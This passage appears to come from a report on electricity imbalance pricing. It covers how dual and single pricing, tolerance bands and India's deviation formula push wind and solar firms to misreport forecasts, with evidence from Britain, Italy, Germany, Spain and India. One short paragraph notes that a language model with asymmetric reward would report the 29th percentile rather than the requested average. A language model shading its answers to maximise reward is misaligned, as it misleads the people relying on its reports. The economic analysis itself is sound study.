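When surplus earned nothing, the sorted bid earned the most, and the forecast bid earned less than the fixed bid, which ignored the weather forecast. When surplus earned half the normal price, the forecast bid beat the fixed bid in most cases, but the sorted bid still earned the most.

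This is weaker support for quantile bidding than it looks. The wind speeds were regional averages that were usually too low for the site, so some of the sorted bid's advantage came from correcting a poor forecast. The study didn't compare the sorted bid with a bid of the average output for each class of day, so it doesn't show how much the quantile itself added.

### Caution and pooling

A firm that worries about bad half hours will schedule less than the formula recommends, because calm weather leaves it short. Dent and colleagues model a firm that looks only at the average of its worst outcomes. If it averages the worst half, the best quantile in the example falls from 29 to 14 per cent and the schedule from 34.3 to 29.3 MWh. A firm with no such worries would choose the same schedule if it expected to pay £170 for a shortfall instead of £100, so an outsider who sees only the schedule can't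 tell which kind of firm submitted it.

Dent and colleagues doubt that wind firms should be this cautious about single periods. A year has more than 17,000 half-hour periods, so good and bad luck mostly cancel out. They suggest a systematic error in a firm's forecasts could be the greater danger.

Firms can also reduce penalties by pooling wind farms. Suppose one farm has a surplus of 3 MWh and another is 3 MWh short. They lose £210 between them if they settle separately at the average prices above, but nothing if they settle together, although the grid receives the same electricity either way.

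Pooling also brings the schedule closer to the average. Two farms like the one in the example, with unrelated forecast errors, would produce 80 MWh in total on average. They would schedule 68.7 MWh in total if they acted separately and 72 MWh if they acted as one. Pooling would cut their expected penalties by 29 per cent. Neighbouring farms would save less, since the same weather causes their errors. Large owners get this benefit even if they forecast no better than small ones.

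### What British firms did

The simulations show what a firm should do to maximise income. Evidence of what firms did comes mainly from the British energy regulator, Ofgem, and much of it covers companies other than wind farms.

Separate prices began in England and Wales in March 2001. Ofgem's *The New Electricity Trading Arrangements* (2001) reports that over the first three months, generators tended to plan more output than the country needed. Ofgem's *The review of the first year of NETA* (2002) describes how firms avoided shortfalls. Suppliers, the companies that sell electricity to customers, typically bought more than they expected to need, and generators ran some plants below full power so that they could raise output if another plant failed. The formula predicts this direction, since being short usually cost more. But the gap between the two prices fell from £70 to £17 per MWh during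 the year, and the review doesn't compare firms' positions with their forecasts, so it can't show whether they chose the right quantile or were just being careful.

Surpluses were still common at the end of dual pricing. Ofgem's *Analysis of the first phase of the Electricity Balancing Significant Code Review* (2018) reports that the grid had a surplus 62 per cent of the time in the two years before November 2015, when Britain moved to a single price. Over that period, every type of firm held a surplus overall except renewable generators, which were short.

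The formula gave firms only a weak reason to bias their schedules in either direction in those years. The imbalance price averaged about £33 when the grid had a surplus and £60 when it was short. At a forward price of £41, the average for 2014/15, the expected penalties were about £5 per MWh for a surplus and £7 for a shortfall, so the best schedule was roughly the 41 per cent quantile. At a forward price of £43, it would be the 49 per cent quantile. The renewable generators' shortfall is therefore poor evidence against the formula, and average penalties explain little of everyone else's surplus. Caution is a more likely explanation, because prices varied more than three times as much in short periods as in surplus periods, and reached £429 when the grid was short.

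Surpluses became more common after dual pricing ended, when they should have become less common if it had been their main cause. The grid had a surplus 68 per cent of the time, and renewable generators moved into surplus too. But the reform also made shortages more expensive, and the average price when the grid was short rose to £71, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dual pricing. The size of the rise also depends on which years are compared. *P305 Post Implementation Review* (Tribe, 2017), a study for Elexon, gives the share of half hours in surplus as 62, 65 and 57 per cent in the last three years before the reform and 69 per cent in the first year after it. The rise from the year just before the reform is 12 percentage points, twice the rise in Ofgem's comparison.

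Tribe has better evidence that firms responded to the price gap itself. British firms have one account for production and another for consumption, and Elexon calculates an imbalance for each. Under dual pricing, a surplus in one account and a shortfall in the other could cost money even if they cancelled out, so firms had a reason to transfer electricity between the accounts, for a fee of only £0.0005 per MWh. With a single price, opposite imbalances cancel in the bill without a transfer. After the reform, firms left more volume unmatched between their two accounts, and most of the increase came from traders that owned no power plants. Some of it came from newer traders who had never arranged transfers, but the rest is what we would expect if firms had balanced the accounts only because the prices differed.

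A language model that forecasts an amount has the same incentive if its reward falls by 50 points for each unit it overstates and by 20 for each unit it understates. It then maximises its expected reward by reporting the 29th percentile of its forecast distribution, even if the prompt asks for the average.

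## When deviating from the forecast can earn money

Under single pricing, a producer can earn money from an imbalance that helps the grid. The imbalance price is usually above the day-ahead price when the grid is short of power, which makes a surplus profitable, and below it when the grid has too much, which makes a shortfall profitable.

Single pricing is now the norm in Europe. Compass Lexecon counts 24 EU member states that used it in June 2026. Only Spain, Portugal and the Netherlands still had dual pricing, and Spain applied it in about two thirds of periods.

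### Why the wind forecast drops out

A firm sells its schedule at the day-ahead price and settles the rest of its output, positive or negative, at the imbalance price. Its income is

day-ahead price × schedule + imbalance price × (output − schedule),

which is the same as

imbalance price × output + (day-ahead price − imbalance price) × schedule.

The firm controls only the schedule, which appears only in the last term. If the firm expects the imbalance price to be the higher of the two, every MWh it schedules loses money on average, so the best schedule is zero. If it expects the imbalance price to be lower, the best schedule is the most it can sell, which is usually its full capacity. The firm can use its output forecast to estimate its earnings, but the best schedule doesn't depend on that forecast.

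*Risk Constrained Trading Strategies for Stochastic Generation with a Single-Price Balancing Market* (Browell, 2017) derives this result for a firm that is too small to affect prices and cares only about its average income (is risk-neutral). Such a firm has little reason to forecast its own output well. Wind still matters indirectly, because a windy day across the country makes a surplus more likely and lowers the imbalance price, but the firm needs only a national forecast to anticipate this.

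Italian prices show how large the incentive can be. Clò and Fumagalli (2019), in *The effect of price regulation on energy imbalances*, give averages for January 2015 to July 2016 in the southern of Italy's two settlement zones, which covers everything outside the north. The day-ahead price was €47.00 per MWh. The operator paid €108.26 for extra power and received €11.86 for power it sold back, and the grid had a surplus in 54 per cent of hours. The expected imbalance price was therefore roughly

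0.54 × 11.86 + 0.46 × 108.26 = €56.20.

Take a wind farm that can produce at most 50 MWh in a period and expects to produce 30.

| Schedule | Day-ahead income | Expected imbalance income | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 MWh | €0 | €1,686 | €1,686 |
| 30 MWh | €1,410 | €0 | €1,410 |
| 50 MWh | €2,350 | −€1,124 | €1,226 |

The honest schedule earns €276 less than a schedule of zero. A retailer could make the same €9.20 per MWh by buying more power than its customers would use and selling the rest to the operator at the imbalance price.

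Holding a surplus was profitable even though the grid was in surplus more often than not, because shortage prices were much further from the day-ahead price than surplus prices were. At these average prices, holding a surplus is profitable as long as the chance of a shortage is above 36 per cent, and it was 46 per cent.

Under dual pricing, the best schedule at the same prices would have been the 40 per cent quantile, so the farm would still have needed its wind forecast. Under single pricing, expected income is a straight-line function of the schedule, as it is with the linear score, so the best schedule is the lowest or highest one allowed. A reader can then learn from the schedule only whether the firm expects the imbalance price to be above or below the day-ahead price. If the firm expects the two prices to be equal, every schedule has the same expected income, so the firm gains nothing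 by submitting its honest forecast.

The Italian calculation is a simplification. It combines averages over nearly 14,000 hours, whereas a trader would estimate the prices and the chance of a shortage for each hour. It also assumes that the operator's buying price was the same in hours of shortage as in other hours, and that no one would object if the firm sold nothing day-ahead.

### How much a farm could make

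Browell tested the strategy on five British wind farms over the first six months after Britain adopted a single price in November 2015. Scheduling the forecast output earned £34.82 per MWh generated. Scheduling either zero or full capacity, depending on forecasts of prices and the chance of a shortage, earned £39.00, or 12 per cent more. The farms' average imbalance rose from 9 to 46 per cent of capacity. A real trader would probably have earned somewhat less, because the model that predicted shortages was trained on all the other days in the sample, including later ones.

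A perfect forecast of the farms' own output would have earned £34.66, slightly less than the imperfect one, because the farms' errors had, on balance, helped the grid.

Even cautious farms might still not have been honest. When Browell moved the schedule by half the forecast, for example from 30 MWh to 15 or 45, income rose to £36.65. The risk of a very bad period fell because this small bet on the state of the grid partly protected the farms against their own forecast errors.

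*Value of Forecast for a wind power plant Owner* (2021), by the Danish consultancy Ea Energy Analyses, reports a similar simulation for a 100 MW offshore farm, using German prices from January 2019 to July 2020. The farm used a crude trading rule that assumed any shortage or surplus on the grid would recur at the same time the next day. It bid 0 MW when it expected a shortage and 100 MW when it expected a surplus. This earned 11 per cent more than bidding the forecast, while honestly bidding a perfect wind forecast earned only 5 per cent more.

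The simulation first assumed that the farm did not move the imbalance price. That is doubtful even for a farm of this size, because Germany's total imbalance averaged only about 100 MWh per quarter hour and the farm could add 25 MWh to it. Ea Energy Analyses repeated the calculation with the price moving by €0.25 for each MWh the farm added or removed. The crude strategy then earned 6 per cent less than honest bidding.

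A firm that knew about this effect would deviate less, and its wind forecast would matter again. Suppose a surplus sells for *g* more than the day-ahead price on average, but each MWh of the farm's own surplus lowers the imbalance price by *s*. A surplus of *x* MWh then gains

*x*(*g* − *sx*) = *gx* − *sx*².

The second part is a charge on the squared imbalance, which on its own would make the farm's average output the best schedule. The first part shifts the best schedule to the average minus *g*/(2*s*). With the Italian gap of €9.20 and the slope of €0.25, the shift is 18.4 MWh, so the farm that expects 30 MWh would schedule 11.6. An engineer who knew the gap and the slope could add the 18.4 back to recover the forecast, but this is impossible when the farm is too small to affect the price.

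### The Italian reform

Simulations show only that firms could have earned money by deviating from their forecasts. In 2016 Italy's regulator changed the rule for some firms, which offers a test of whether they did. Until the end of July, the retailers and traders who bought power for consumers faced single pricing. From 1 August, the regulator applied dual pricing to any part of their imbalance above 15 per cent of their schedule. Wind and solar farms stayed under the old rule.

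Clò and Fumagalli needed to know how far off honest buyers' forecasts would have been, since nobody can predict consumption exactly. They used the grid operator's day-ahead consumption forecast as the benchmark. The operator makes that forecast to run the grid, and the imbalance price gives it no reason to forecast too high or too low.

| Average per hour, southern zone | Before the reform | After the reform |
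|---|---|---|
| Firms' purchases minus actual consumption | 285 MWh | 26 MWh |
| Operator's forecast minus actual consumption | 19 MWh | 37 MWh |

Firms had been buying too much, which the prices rewarded, and afterwards they almost stopped doing so. The average surplus fell by about 284 MWh (standard error 48) relative to the operator's error, after adjusting for season, hour and unexpected temperatures. A fall this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

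Two other results suggest that the surplus was deliberate. Before the reform, firms overbought more on days that followed high imbalance prices, and less on days that followed high day-ahead prices or a surplus on the grid. After the reform, the standard deviation of their imbalances fell from 1,263 to 676 MWh, while the operator's fell only from 557 to 503 MWh. Firms had evidently been taking large positions in both directions, which mostly cancel out in an average.

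A change in market prices does not explain the fall, because at the average prices after the reform, overbuying under the old rule would still have earned about €10.70 per MWh, slightly more than before the reform.

It is much less clear that dual pricing caused the fall in overbuying. A firm could still have profited by buying 10 per cent too much, because it would have earned the single price on all of the excess. Yet the average surplus fell below the operator's own error. Fear of investigation may have led firms to balance their purchases, whatever the price rule. The regulator published its plans on 16 June, and on 24 June it opened proceedings against a number of firms with unusual imbalances. The proceedings and the reform came less than six weeks apart, and Clò and Fumagalli have no group of firms that faced one without the other. Wind and solar farms might have been such a group,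 but the study does not report how their imbalances changed after the reform.

A further difficulty is that the estimated fall shrinks from 284 to 57 MWh when Clò and Fumagalli add the northern zone to the analysis. They treat this as confirmation because the effect is still statistically significant. But the two zones contribute the same number of hours, so if the combined figure is a plain average, the northern surplus must have grown by about 170 MWh relative to the operator's error. A national rule that reduced overbuying in the south should not have had the opposite effect in the north.

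The reform is therefore good evidence that southern buyers had deviated on purpose, but weaker evidence of why they stopped. It provides little direct evidence about wind farms, whose rule did not change.

### Germany before 2012

German firms could judge unusually easily whether deviating from their forecasts was likely to earn money. Just and Weber (2015), in *Strategic behavior in the German balancing energy mechanism*, explain that the grid operators bought most of their reserve energy in monthly auctions, which fixed its price long before delivery. Traders therefore knew that the imbalance price would be about €120 per MWh if the grid was short and about −€20 if it was long (a negative price meant that a firm had to pay to get rid of a surplus). The market price of electricity changed every hour and was almost unrelated to either figure.

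If the market price rose above €120, a retailer saved money by buying too little and taking the rest from the operator, whether the grid was short or in surplus. If the price fell below −€20, it gained by buying too much, again in either state. Between those prices, whether a deviation paid off depended on the state of the grid. If shortage and surplus were equally likely, the retailer did best to buy too much at market prices below €50 and too little at prices above that.

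Just and Weber model many firms making this bet at once. Each firm that buys too little makes a shortage more likely, and buying too little loses money in a shortage. This limits how much firms deviate. But each firm ignores the harm it does to the others' bets, so the total deviation grows with the number of firms making the bet. In the model, large and small firms deviate by the same number of MWh, so a small firm's schedule differs from its forecast by a larger percentage.

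The data fit the model well. Just and Weber examined quarter-hourly imbalances from May 2009 to April 2010 in two zones, one of them run jointly by three of the four German operators. In that zone, the grid was short in 80 per cent of the quarter hours with market prices above €120, by 488 MW on average, and long in 74 per cent of those with prices below −€20, by 819 MW. The other zone showed the same pattern. Such prices were rare, with 64 quarter hours above €120 and 196 below −€20. At prices between these extremes, the average imbalance also moved from surplus to shortage as prices rose, close to what the model predicts for ten strategic firms.

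Individual firms' schedules were secret, so the study can't show which firms deviated. A shortage at a high price also doesn't prove intent, because an unexpected shortage pushes up prices in the last hours of trading. Just and Weber also ran the analysis with day-ahead prices, because more electricity is traded in that market, and found nearly the same pattern. Day-ahead prices are fixed before any such surprise, so surprises are unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

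All this was against the rules, which required firms to submit their best estimates, and the operators' contracts let them drop a firm that ran short on purpose. The clauses seem to have had some effect at the extremes, where firms exploited the safe bets less than they could have, perhaps because an imbalance too big for the reserves would have brought in the regulator. Otherwise they did little, since it is hard to prove that a forecast was dishonest when honest forecasts are often wrong too.

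Just and Weber estimate that the deviations earned firms about €18 million over the year and cost consumers €200–300 million, though they describe the calculation as rough. About €67 million of the cost went on extra reserve capacity. Most of the cost was a transfer from consumers to generators through higher market prices, rather than waste.

In December 2012, after a cold spell in which the country came close to a blackout, the German regulator ordered that the imbalance price be at least the market price during a shortage and no higher than the market price during a surplus. This ended the safe bets, but riskier ones remained possible. The regulator also added a surcharge for very large imbalances, which would have applied in only 0.2 per cent of quarter hours in the years Just and Weber studied.

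### Spanish wind farms between two markets

A firm can profit from a false schedule without incurring an imbalance if it corrects the schedule before delivery. Spain and Portugal share a day-ahead auction followed by several more auctions before delivery. Ito and Reguant (2014), in *Sequential Markets, Market Power and Arbitrage*, found that prices were systematically higher in the first auction than in the later ones. They attributed the gap to a few dominant firms with about 70 per cent of the market, which held back output in the day-ahead auction to keep the price up, then sold more in the later auctions.

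Anyone else could profit by selling too much in the first auction and buying the excess back more cheaply. Most power stations couldn't do this on a large scale because the rules forbade them to sell more than their capacity. Wind farms rarely run at full capacity, so they had room to oversell. They also had an excuse for overselling, since the regulator discouraged systematic changes of plan but expected wind forecasts to change.

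Small firms' wind farms oversold in the day-ahead market and bought back the difference later. Dominant firms' wind farms did not, since overselling would have lowered the day-ahead price for all the company's other plants. Bad forecasting would not easily explain why errors depended on who owned the turbines, so this comparison is stronger evidence of deliberate overselling than an average bias would be.

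Later subsidy changes provided an even better test. Fabra and Imelda (2020), in *Market Power and Price Discrimination*, studied wind farms that at first received the market price plus a premium. In February 2013 the government gave them a fixed price per MWh instead, so they no longer gained from selling in the higher-priced auction, and they stopped overselling. In June 2014 the government tied their income to market prices again, and the farms resumed overselling.

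Fabra and Imelda compared the wind farms with independent retailers, whose incentives had not changed. They also compared them with other renewable generators, which did not make the same switch in 2013 but had similar incentives to the wind farms afterward. Both comparisons produced the same result. For it to be a coincidence, the bias in the farms' schedules would have had to shift twice for unrelated reasons, in opposite directions, on the dates when the payments changed. No other evidence here links a bias in schedules so closely to money.

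The fixed price stopped farms from overselling by removing their reason to do it, even though it didn't reward accuracy. It paid a farm the same whatever the farm offered in the first auction, like the flat fee that is proper but not strictly proper.

The price gap between the two markets widened when offers became more accurate, because the wind farms were no longer narrowing it by overselling. Consumers may still have gained, since the dominant firms' average mark-up over cost was 6.3 per cent in the fixed-price period, compared with 8.3 per cent before and 10.9 per cent after. Fabra and Imelda attribute the lower mark-up to the dominant firms' own wind farms, which no longer earned more when the company pushed up the market price. However, overselling had tended to lower day-ahead prices. Ito and Reguant calculate that eliminating the gap through trading would have reduced consumers' costs,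 although it would also have shifted some production to more expensive plants.

### Countries compared

If single pricing encourages firms to deviate, grids that use it might have larger imbalances. Compass Lexecon compared European countries from 2022 to July 2025 and found that imbalances averaged 2.9 per cent of consumption under single pricing and 2.2 per cent under dual pricing.

The consultancy rightly makes no causal claim. The dual-pricing group never had more than six members, and one of them was Spain, whose large grid would tend to have small percentage imbalances under any rule. Most countries also add charges to the imbalance price, for instance when power is scarce. Single-price countries with such charges had an average imbalance of 2.5 per cent, close to the dual-pricing figure. Those without them averaged 5.8 per cent, but these were only Denmark, Greece and, until mid-2024,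 Poland, which had exceptional spikes. Much of the difference between single and dual pricing may therefore come from these three countries.

Evidence from Switzerland suggests the opposite. It moved from dual to single pricing in January 2026, and its average imbalance over the next two months was 23.6 per cent lower than in December. Among firms with no plants or customers of their own, which are in effect pure traders, 70 per cent of open positions helped the grid. But Swiss imbalances had already been falling, possibly because of better forecasts, and the two months came before the sunny season, when solar output is hardest to predict. Comparing them with a single December can't separate the effect of the new rule from that of the weather.

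Even a reliable comparison would not measure honesty, because these figures are for the whole grid's imbalance, which falls when firms deviate in the helpful direction. The Swiss grid could have become better balanced because traders' schedules had become less accurate.

### When a deviation helps the grid

The case for single pricing is that a profitable deviation is also a useful one. Suppose the Italian wind farm expects 30 MWh but sells only 20 day-ahead. The wind is the same either way, but the day-ahead market now has to schedule another 10 MWh from some other plant, at about €47 each. If the grid turns out to be short, those 10 MWh spare the operator from buying at €108.26 and save €61.26 each. If the grid has a surplus, the operator has to sell them off at €11.86 and loses €35.14 each. The average saving is

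0.46 × 61.26 − 0.54 × 35.14 = €9.20 per MWh,

which is exactly what the farm earns. The honest schedule would have been a better forecast of the wind and a worse plan for the grid.

If enough firms did this, it would also stop being profitable. As more of them held a surplus, shortages would become rarer and the expected imbalance price would fall towards the day-ahead price. Dual pricing prevents this correction because firms no longer earn extra by holding a surplus.

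The argument depends on the imbalance price covering the full cost of an imbalance, and Just and Weber object that the German price did not. It covered the energy that operators took from their reserves, but consumers paid separately for keeping the reserves ready. A firm could therefore profit from a deviation that cost the country more than it saved. In a 2011 study, Möller, Rachev and Fabozzi found the same trading in Germany but judged it useful because it reduced price peaks and made market power harder to exploit. Just and Weber accept those benefits but think the cost of the extra reserves outweighs them. Much of their estimate consists of indirect effects on market prices, so it is uncertain whether the cost does outweigh the benefits.

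Firms also have to guess correctly whether the grid will be short of power or in surplus. The modest profits in the simulations suggest that they can do this only slightly better than chance a day ahead. They can do better close to delivery if the operator tells them the state of the grid. According to Compass Lexecon, some operators want firms to help balance the grid and publish the figures within the same 15-minute period, while others delay them by 10 to 15 minutes because they fear that firms will exploit them. If too many firms respond to the same signal, they can turn a shortage into a surplus, and some operators switch to dual pricing in periods when they have had to correct in both directions. Norway has single pricing but uses legal and contractual rules to stop firms from deviating on purpose, so its firms may not pursue these profits.

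An operator that receives a schedule of 0 MWh from one wind farm and 50 MWh from another learns what their traders think about prices, but it must get its wind forecast elsewhere. Britain's separate physical notification solves this problem only if firms have a reason to fill it in accurately, and the imbalance price doesn't give them one.

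## Tolerance bands and percentage errors

India settles a wind or solar farm's imbalances at the farm's own contract price, whatever the state of the grid, so a farm there has no reason to bet on a shortage the way Italian and German firms did. Its penalty depends on its percentage error, and small errors carry no penalty. Which schedule earns the most depends on both of these rules and on what the error is divided by to get the percentage.

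### India's formula

CERC, the national electricity regulator, set the current rules in its *Central Electricity Regulatory Commission (Deviation Settlement Mechanism and Related Matters) Regulations, 2024*. For each 15-minute period, a farm's percentage error is

100 × (actual output − schedule) / (X% of available capacity + (100 − X)% of schedule).

Available capacity is the combined rating of the turbines or solar inverters able to generate in that period. CERC chooses the weight X. When X is 100 per cent, the formula divides the error by available capacity alone, and when X is zero, it divides by the schedule alone.

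The buyer pays the contract price for the scheduled amount. The farm then receives money for any surplus or pays for any shortfall, at tiered rates that get worse for the farm as the percentage error rises. CERC narrowed the tiers on 1 April 2026. Hybrid wind-solar plants have the same tiers as solar plants.

| Solar, before April 2026 | Solar, since | Wind, before April 2026 | Wind, since | Farm receives for surplus | Farm pays for shortfall |
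|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | Up to 5% | Up to 15% | Up to 10% | 100% of contract price | 100% of contract price |
| 10–15% | 5–10% | 15–20% | 10–15% | 90% | 110% |
| Above 15% | Above 10% | Above 20% | Above 15% | Nothing | 200% |

Each rate applies only to the part of the error that lies in its tier. For example, a wind farm with 400 MW of working turbines could deliver 100 MWh in 15 minutes, so with X at 100 per cent, each MWh of error is one percentage point. At a hypothetical contract price of ₹3,000 per MWh, if the farm schedules 40 MWh and produces 60, it receives the full price for the first 10 MWh of surplus, ₹2,700 per MWh for the next 5, and nothing for the last 5. It earns ₹16,500 less than if it had scheduled 60. Under the wider tiers that applied until March 2026, the same error would have cost ₹1,500.

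A shortfall of 20 MWh also costs ₹16,500. The penalty per MWh in both directions is zero in the first tier, a tenth of the contract price in the second and the whole price in the third. The rule therefore lacks the unequal charges that push a schedule up or down under dual pricing.

It also gives farms no reason to help the grid. On 25 May 2025, low demand left India with too much power, and the grid's frequency was above its permitted range for about 30 per cent of the day. A solar farm that produced slightly more than its schedule still earned its full contract price. CERC has since asked its staff to draft a rule that would end payment for surplus at such times.

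### Errors that cost nothing

Suppose the wind farm is sure it will produce between 35 and 45 MWh. Any schedule from 35 to 45 keeps its error within the penalty-free 10 per cent, so an honest report of 40 earns no more than a report of 35 or 45. Within that range the rule is proper but not strictly proper, and even a tiny side payment can decide what the farm declares. Under the old 15 per cent band, any schedule from 30 to 50 would have avoided a penalty.

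*Impact of Energy Imbalance Tariff on Wind Energy*, by Wan, Milligan and Kirby, models a tariff that the US energy regulator adopted in 2007. As modelled, the tariff contained such a side payment. Errors of up to 1.5 per cent of the schedule, or 2 MW if that was more, counted as small. The operator netted small surpluses against small shortfalls over a month and settled the remainder at an average price. But the farm sold its scheduled output at each hour's price. It could declare 2 MWh too much for an hour when power cost $100 per MWh and 2 MWh too little for an hour when it cost $20. The errors would cancel, leaving the farm with an extra $160. This is a deduction from the rules, and the study has no data on whether any farm tried it.

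A free band can also distort the schedule when the farm is very uncertain. On the stormy day from the earlier example, the Indian farm has an 80 per cent chance of producing 45 MWh and otherwise produces nothing. Its best schedule is 30 MWh, below both the average (36) and the median (45). If it produces 45 MWh, it exceeds the schedule by 15 MWh, and only the last 5 carry a penalty, at the low rate. If the turbines shut down, it is 30 MWh short, whereas scheduling the median would leave it 45 MWh short. The expected penalty is ₹10,500, compared with ₹12,900 for scheduling the average and ₹18,300 for scheduling the median.

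The operator knows that the farm won't produce 30 MWh, so an engineer who took the schedule for a forecast would be wrong whatever the weather.

### What to divide by

A farm knows better than anyone else how many of its turbines are working. If a quarter of them are broken, its true available capacity is 75 MWh and its free band is 7.5 MWh, so an error of 15 MWh costs ₹12,375. If the farm claims that every turbine works, the band widens to 10 MWh and the penalty for the same error falls to ₹1,500. This lie is easier to catch than a false forecast because inspectors can count turbines. The formula creates this incentive, but that isn't evidence that farms exploit it.

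CERC is phasing capacity out of the formula for a different reason. Its order of 31 March 2026, CERC's *Determination of value of “X” for computation of the deviation* (2026), argues that farms have had since 2015 to improve their forecasts, and that consumers bear the cost of the reserves that cover their errors. The order sets this timetable, which starts more slowly than CERC had first proposed:

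| Year beginning 1 April | X for solar and hybrid | X for wind |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 100% | 100% |
| 2027 | 90% | 95% |
| 2028 | 75% | 85% |
| 2029 | 55% | 65% |
| 2030 | 30% | 35% |
| 2031 onwards | 0% | 0% |

A schedule is usually much smaller than capacity, so the same error is a larger percentage of the schedule. The order illustrates this with figures from the state of Karnataka, where wind output differed from the schedule by more than 250 MW for over 60 per cent of the time. By CERC's account, the share was only about 26 per cent when measured "relative to" available capacity. For solar, the corresponding shares were 37 and 2.6 per cent. The comparison is muddled, because dividing a 250 MW gap by capacity doesn't change the size of the gap, and the order doesn't give the threshold used for the lower figures.

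Dividing by the schedule also creates a problem, because a farm can reduce its percentage error by declaring more output. Suppose outputs of 20 and 60 MWh are equally likely. A schedule of 40 MWh is wrong by 20 MWh either way, or 50 per cent of the schedule. A schedule of 60 MWh is exactly right half the time and 40 MWh too high the other half. Its average error is also 20 MWh, but that is only 33 per cent of the schedule.

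If the penalty were proportional to this percentage, the farm would do best to schedule the level at which the outcomes below it supply half of the expected energy. That level is never below the median, because high outcomes contain more energy than low ones. For a bell-shaped forecast with an average of 40 MWh and a standard deviation of 10, it is 42.4 MWh. Dividing the error by metered output instead would reverse the bias and favour low schedules. In the 20-or-60 example, the average error would be 33 per cent for a schedule of 20 and 100 per cent for 60.

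However, the percentage only determines the tier of India's penalty. The farm then pays by the MWh, so the penalty is not proportional to the percentage. The next table compares schedules for the farm that expects 20 or 60 MWh, under the wind tiers in force since April 2026.

| Schedule | Average error as a share of schedule | Expected penalty, X = 100% | Expected penalty, X = 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
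| 20 MWh | 100% | ₹38,250 | ₹55,650 |
| 40 MWh | 50% | ₹16,500 | ₹42,600 |
| 52 MWh | 38% | ₹26,250 | ₹37,380 |
| 60 MWh | 33% | ₹38,250 | ₹46,950 |

With capacity as the denominator, no schedule beats the honest average of 40 MWh. With the schedule as the denominator, the best schedule is just over 52 MWh, which saves the farm about ₹5,300 compared with scheduling 40. Overstating the schedule widens the cheaper tiers, which saves money until the schedule is high enough that an output of 60 MWh no longer reaches the most expensive tier. In 2029, when X for wind is 65 per cent, the best schedule would be about 48 MWh.

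So the real charge is still biased, though less than the percentages suggest. This example also exaggerates the bias, because few forecasts have two widely separated outcomes. With the bell-shaped forecast and X at zero, the best schedule is 41.2 MWh instead of 40, and the farm would gain only about ₹150 by overstating, or 0.1 per cent of its expected income.

The reform thus removes a reason to overstate capacity and adds a mostly small reason to overstate output. Nobody can yet have observed the second effect among the farms that CERC regulates, because X stays at 100 per cent until the end of March 2027. Tamil Nadu has measured errors against the schedule since April 2024, so a researcher could check whether its farms began to overstate output when farms elsewhere did not. CERC's order cites Tamil Nadu only as proof that the formula is workable.

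Very small schedules can also produce large percentage errors. At dawn a solar farm might schedule 1 MWh and produce 1.5, an error of 50 per cent, though the extra half MWh would cost it only about ₹1,200. If the schedule is zero, the percentage is undefined. One regional power committee asked CERC to keep X at 5 per cent permanently or set a minimum denominator, and CERC told the national dispatch centre to work out a procedure. The American tariff's 2 MW minimum avoided the problem for its free band, and also kept the band from growing with the schedule at any plant smaller than about 133 MW.

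*Determination of value of "X" for computation of the deviation*, Singh's response to CERC from the Indian Institute of Technology Kanpur, proposes instead dividing the deviation by the farm's average metered output at the same time of day over the previous two or three days, smoothed across neighbouring periods. Singh wants to soften the effect of variable weather, but the proposal would also stop farms from widening the band by declaring more. It would work poorly when the weather changes. A wind farm that averaged 10 MWh over two calm days would have a free band of only 1 MWh when a storm arrived.

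### A prize for landing in the band

Some schemes reward a forecast that falls within a set distance of the outcome. The forecaster then does best to report the number most likely to be within that distance. With a margin of 10 MWh, the farm that expects 20 or 60 can never earn the reward by reporting its average of 40, but any report within 10 MWh of 20 or 60 earns it half the time. On the stormy day, a margin of 5 MWh would lead the farm to report about 45 and ignore the one-in-five chance of a shutdown. Similarly, a language model rewarded only for whether its answer is right does best to give its most likely answer, however unsure it is.

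In India, Tata Power and the National Solar Energy Federation proposed something close to this. They asked CERC to link X to the share of time that farms stay within the permitted band. If CERC had agreed, the industry would have gained from schedules that often kept farms within the band, however large the misses were. But a single farm would have had little reason to change its schedule, because its record would barely have changed the national figure.

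### Simulations in which nobody adapts

CERC's evidence for the reform comes mainly from Grid-India, which operates the national grid. Grid-India used 41 weeks of data from 16 solar, wind and hybrid plants in three regions to calculate the effect of different values of X and narrower bands. The plants' forecasts ranged from poor to very good. Wind farms were more sensitive to X than solar farms. Pooling plants at one connection point reduced penalties, as it does under dual pricing.

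Developers complained that 16 plants were too few. CERC replied that the sample was varied enough, and that a separate study by the Prayas Energy Group showed a similar trend. Prayas used two years of 15-minute data covering over 70 per cent of the wind and solar capacity on the interstate grid in the western and southern regions. It found that pooling cut penalties by 30 to 65 per cent, though the benefit shrank quickly once X fell below 60 per cent.

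The Indian Wind Power Association made the more serious objection that no plant in Grid-India's simulation changes its behaviour. The simulation can estimate what the new formula would cost farms that kept scheduling as before. It can't show whether their schedules would become more accurate, as CERC expects, or whether farms would start to overstate.

Estimates of the cost vary widely. The solar federation told CERC that solar and hybrid projects could lose 11 per cent of revenue, cutting their annual rates of return by about 5.5 percentage points, and that wind projects could lose 48 per cent, cutting theirs by about 24 points. In October 2026 the ratings agency Crisil estimated that stricter rules would cut returns by one percentage point at most, according to Business Standard's *Stricter DSM rules may cut renewable project IRRs* (2026). The federation's members would pay the penalties,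 so Crisil's figure deserves more weight, although the two estimates may be based on different rules.

The American study has the same limitation as Grid-India's. Wan and colleagues took three years of output from a 103 MW wind plant in the Midwest. They scheduled each hour by a fixed rule, using the plant's average output over a 60-minute period that ended 80 minutes before the hour began. Outside the free band, the plant received 90 per cent of the hourly price for surplus and paid 110 per cent for shortfall. A harsher third tier began at deviations of 7.5 per cent of the schedule, but the regulator exempted wind from it.

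The tariff cost the plant 1.9 per cent of its revenue on average. Widening the free band from 1.5 to 10 per cent recovered only about 0.3 per cent, and making the forecast 25 per cent more accurate recovered about 0.6 per cent. Because these amounts are so small, the tariff gave wind farms only a weak reason to forecast better, and probably an equally weak one to misreport.

### An accusation of overscheduling

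The closest thing to field evidence from India is an allegation by the dispatch centre of Andhra Pradesh against two wind power companies. Delhi High Court's *Indian Wind Power Association & Ors vs Union Of India* (2026), a judgment of 30 September, describes the dispute. In April 2026 the centre restricted the companies' permission to sell power through the grid, citing "persistent over-scheduling and significant under-injection" as well as unpaid penalties. It offered to restore full permission if they promised to keep to their schedules. They promised this in May, but from June the centre still allowed them to sell only part of their capacity.

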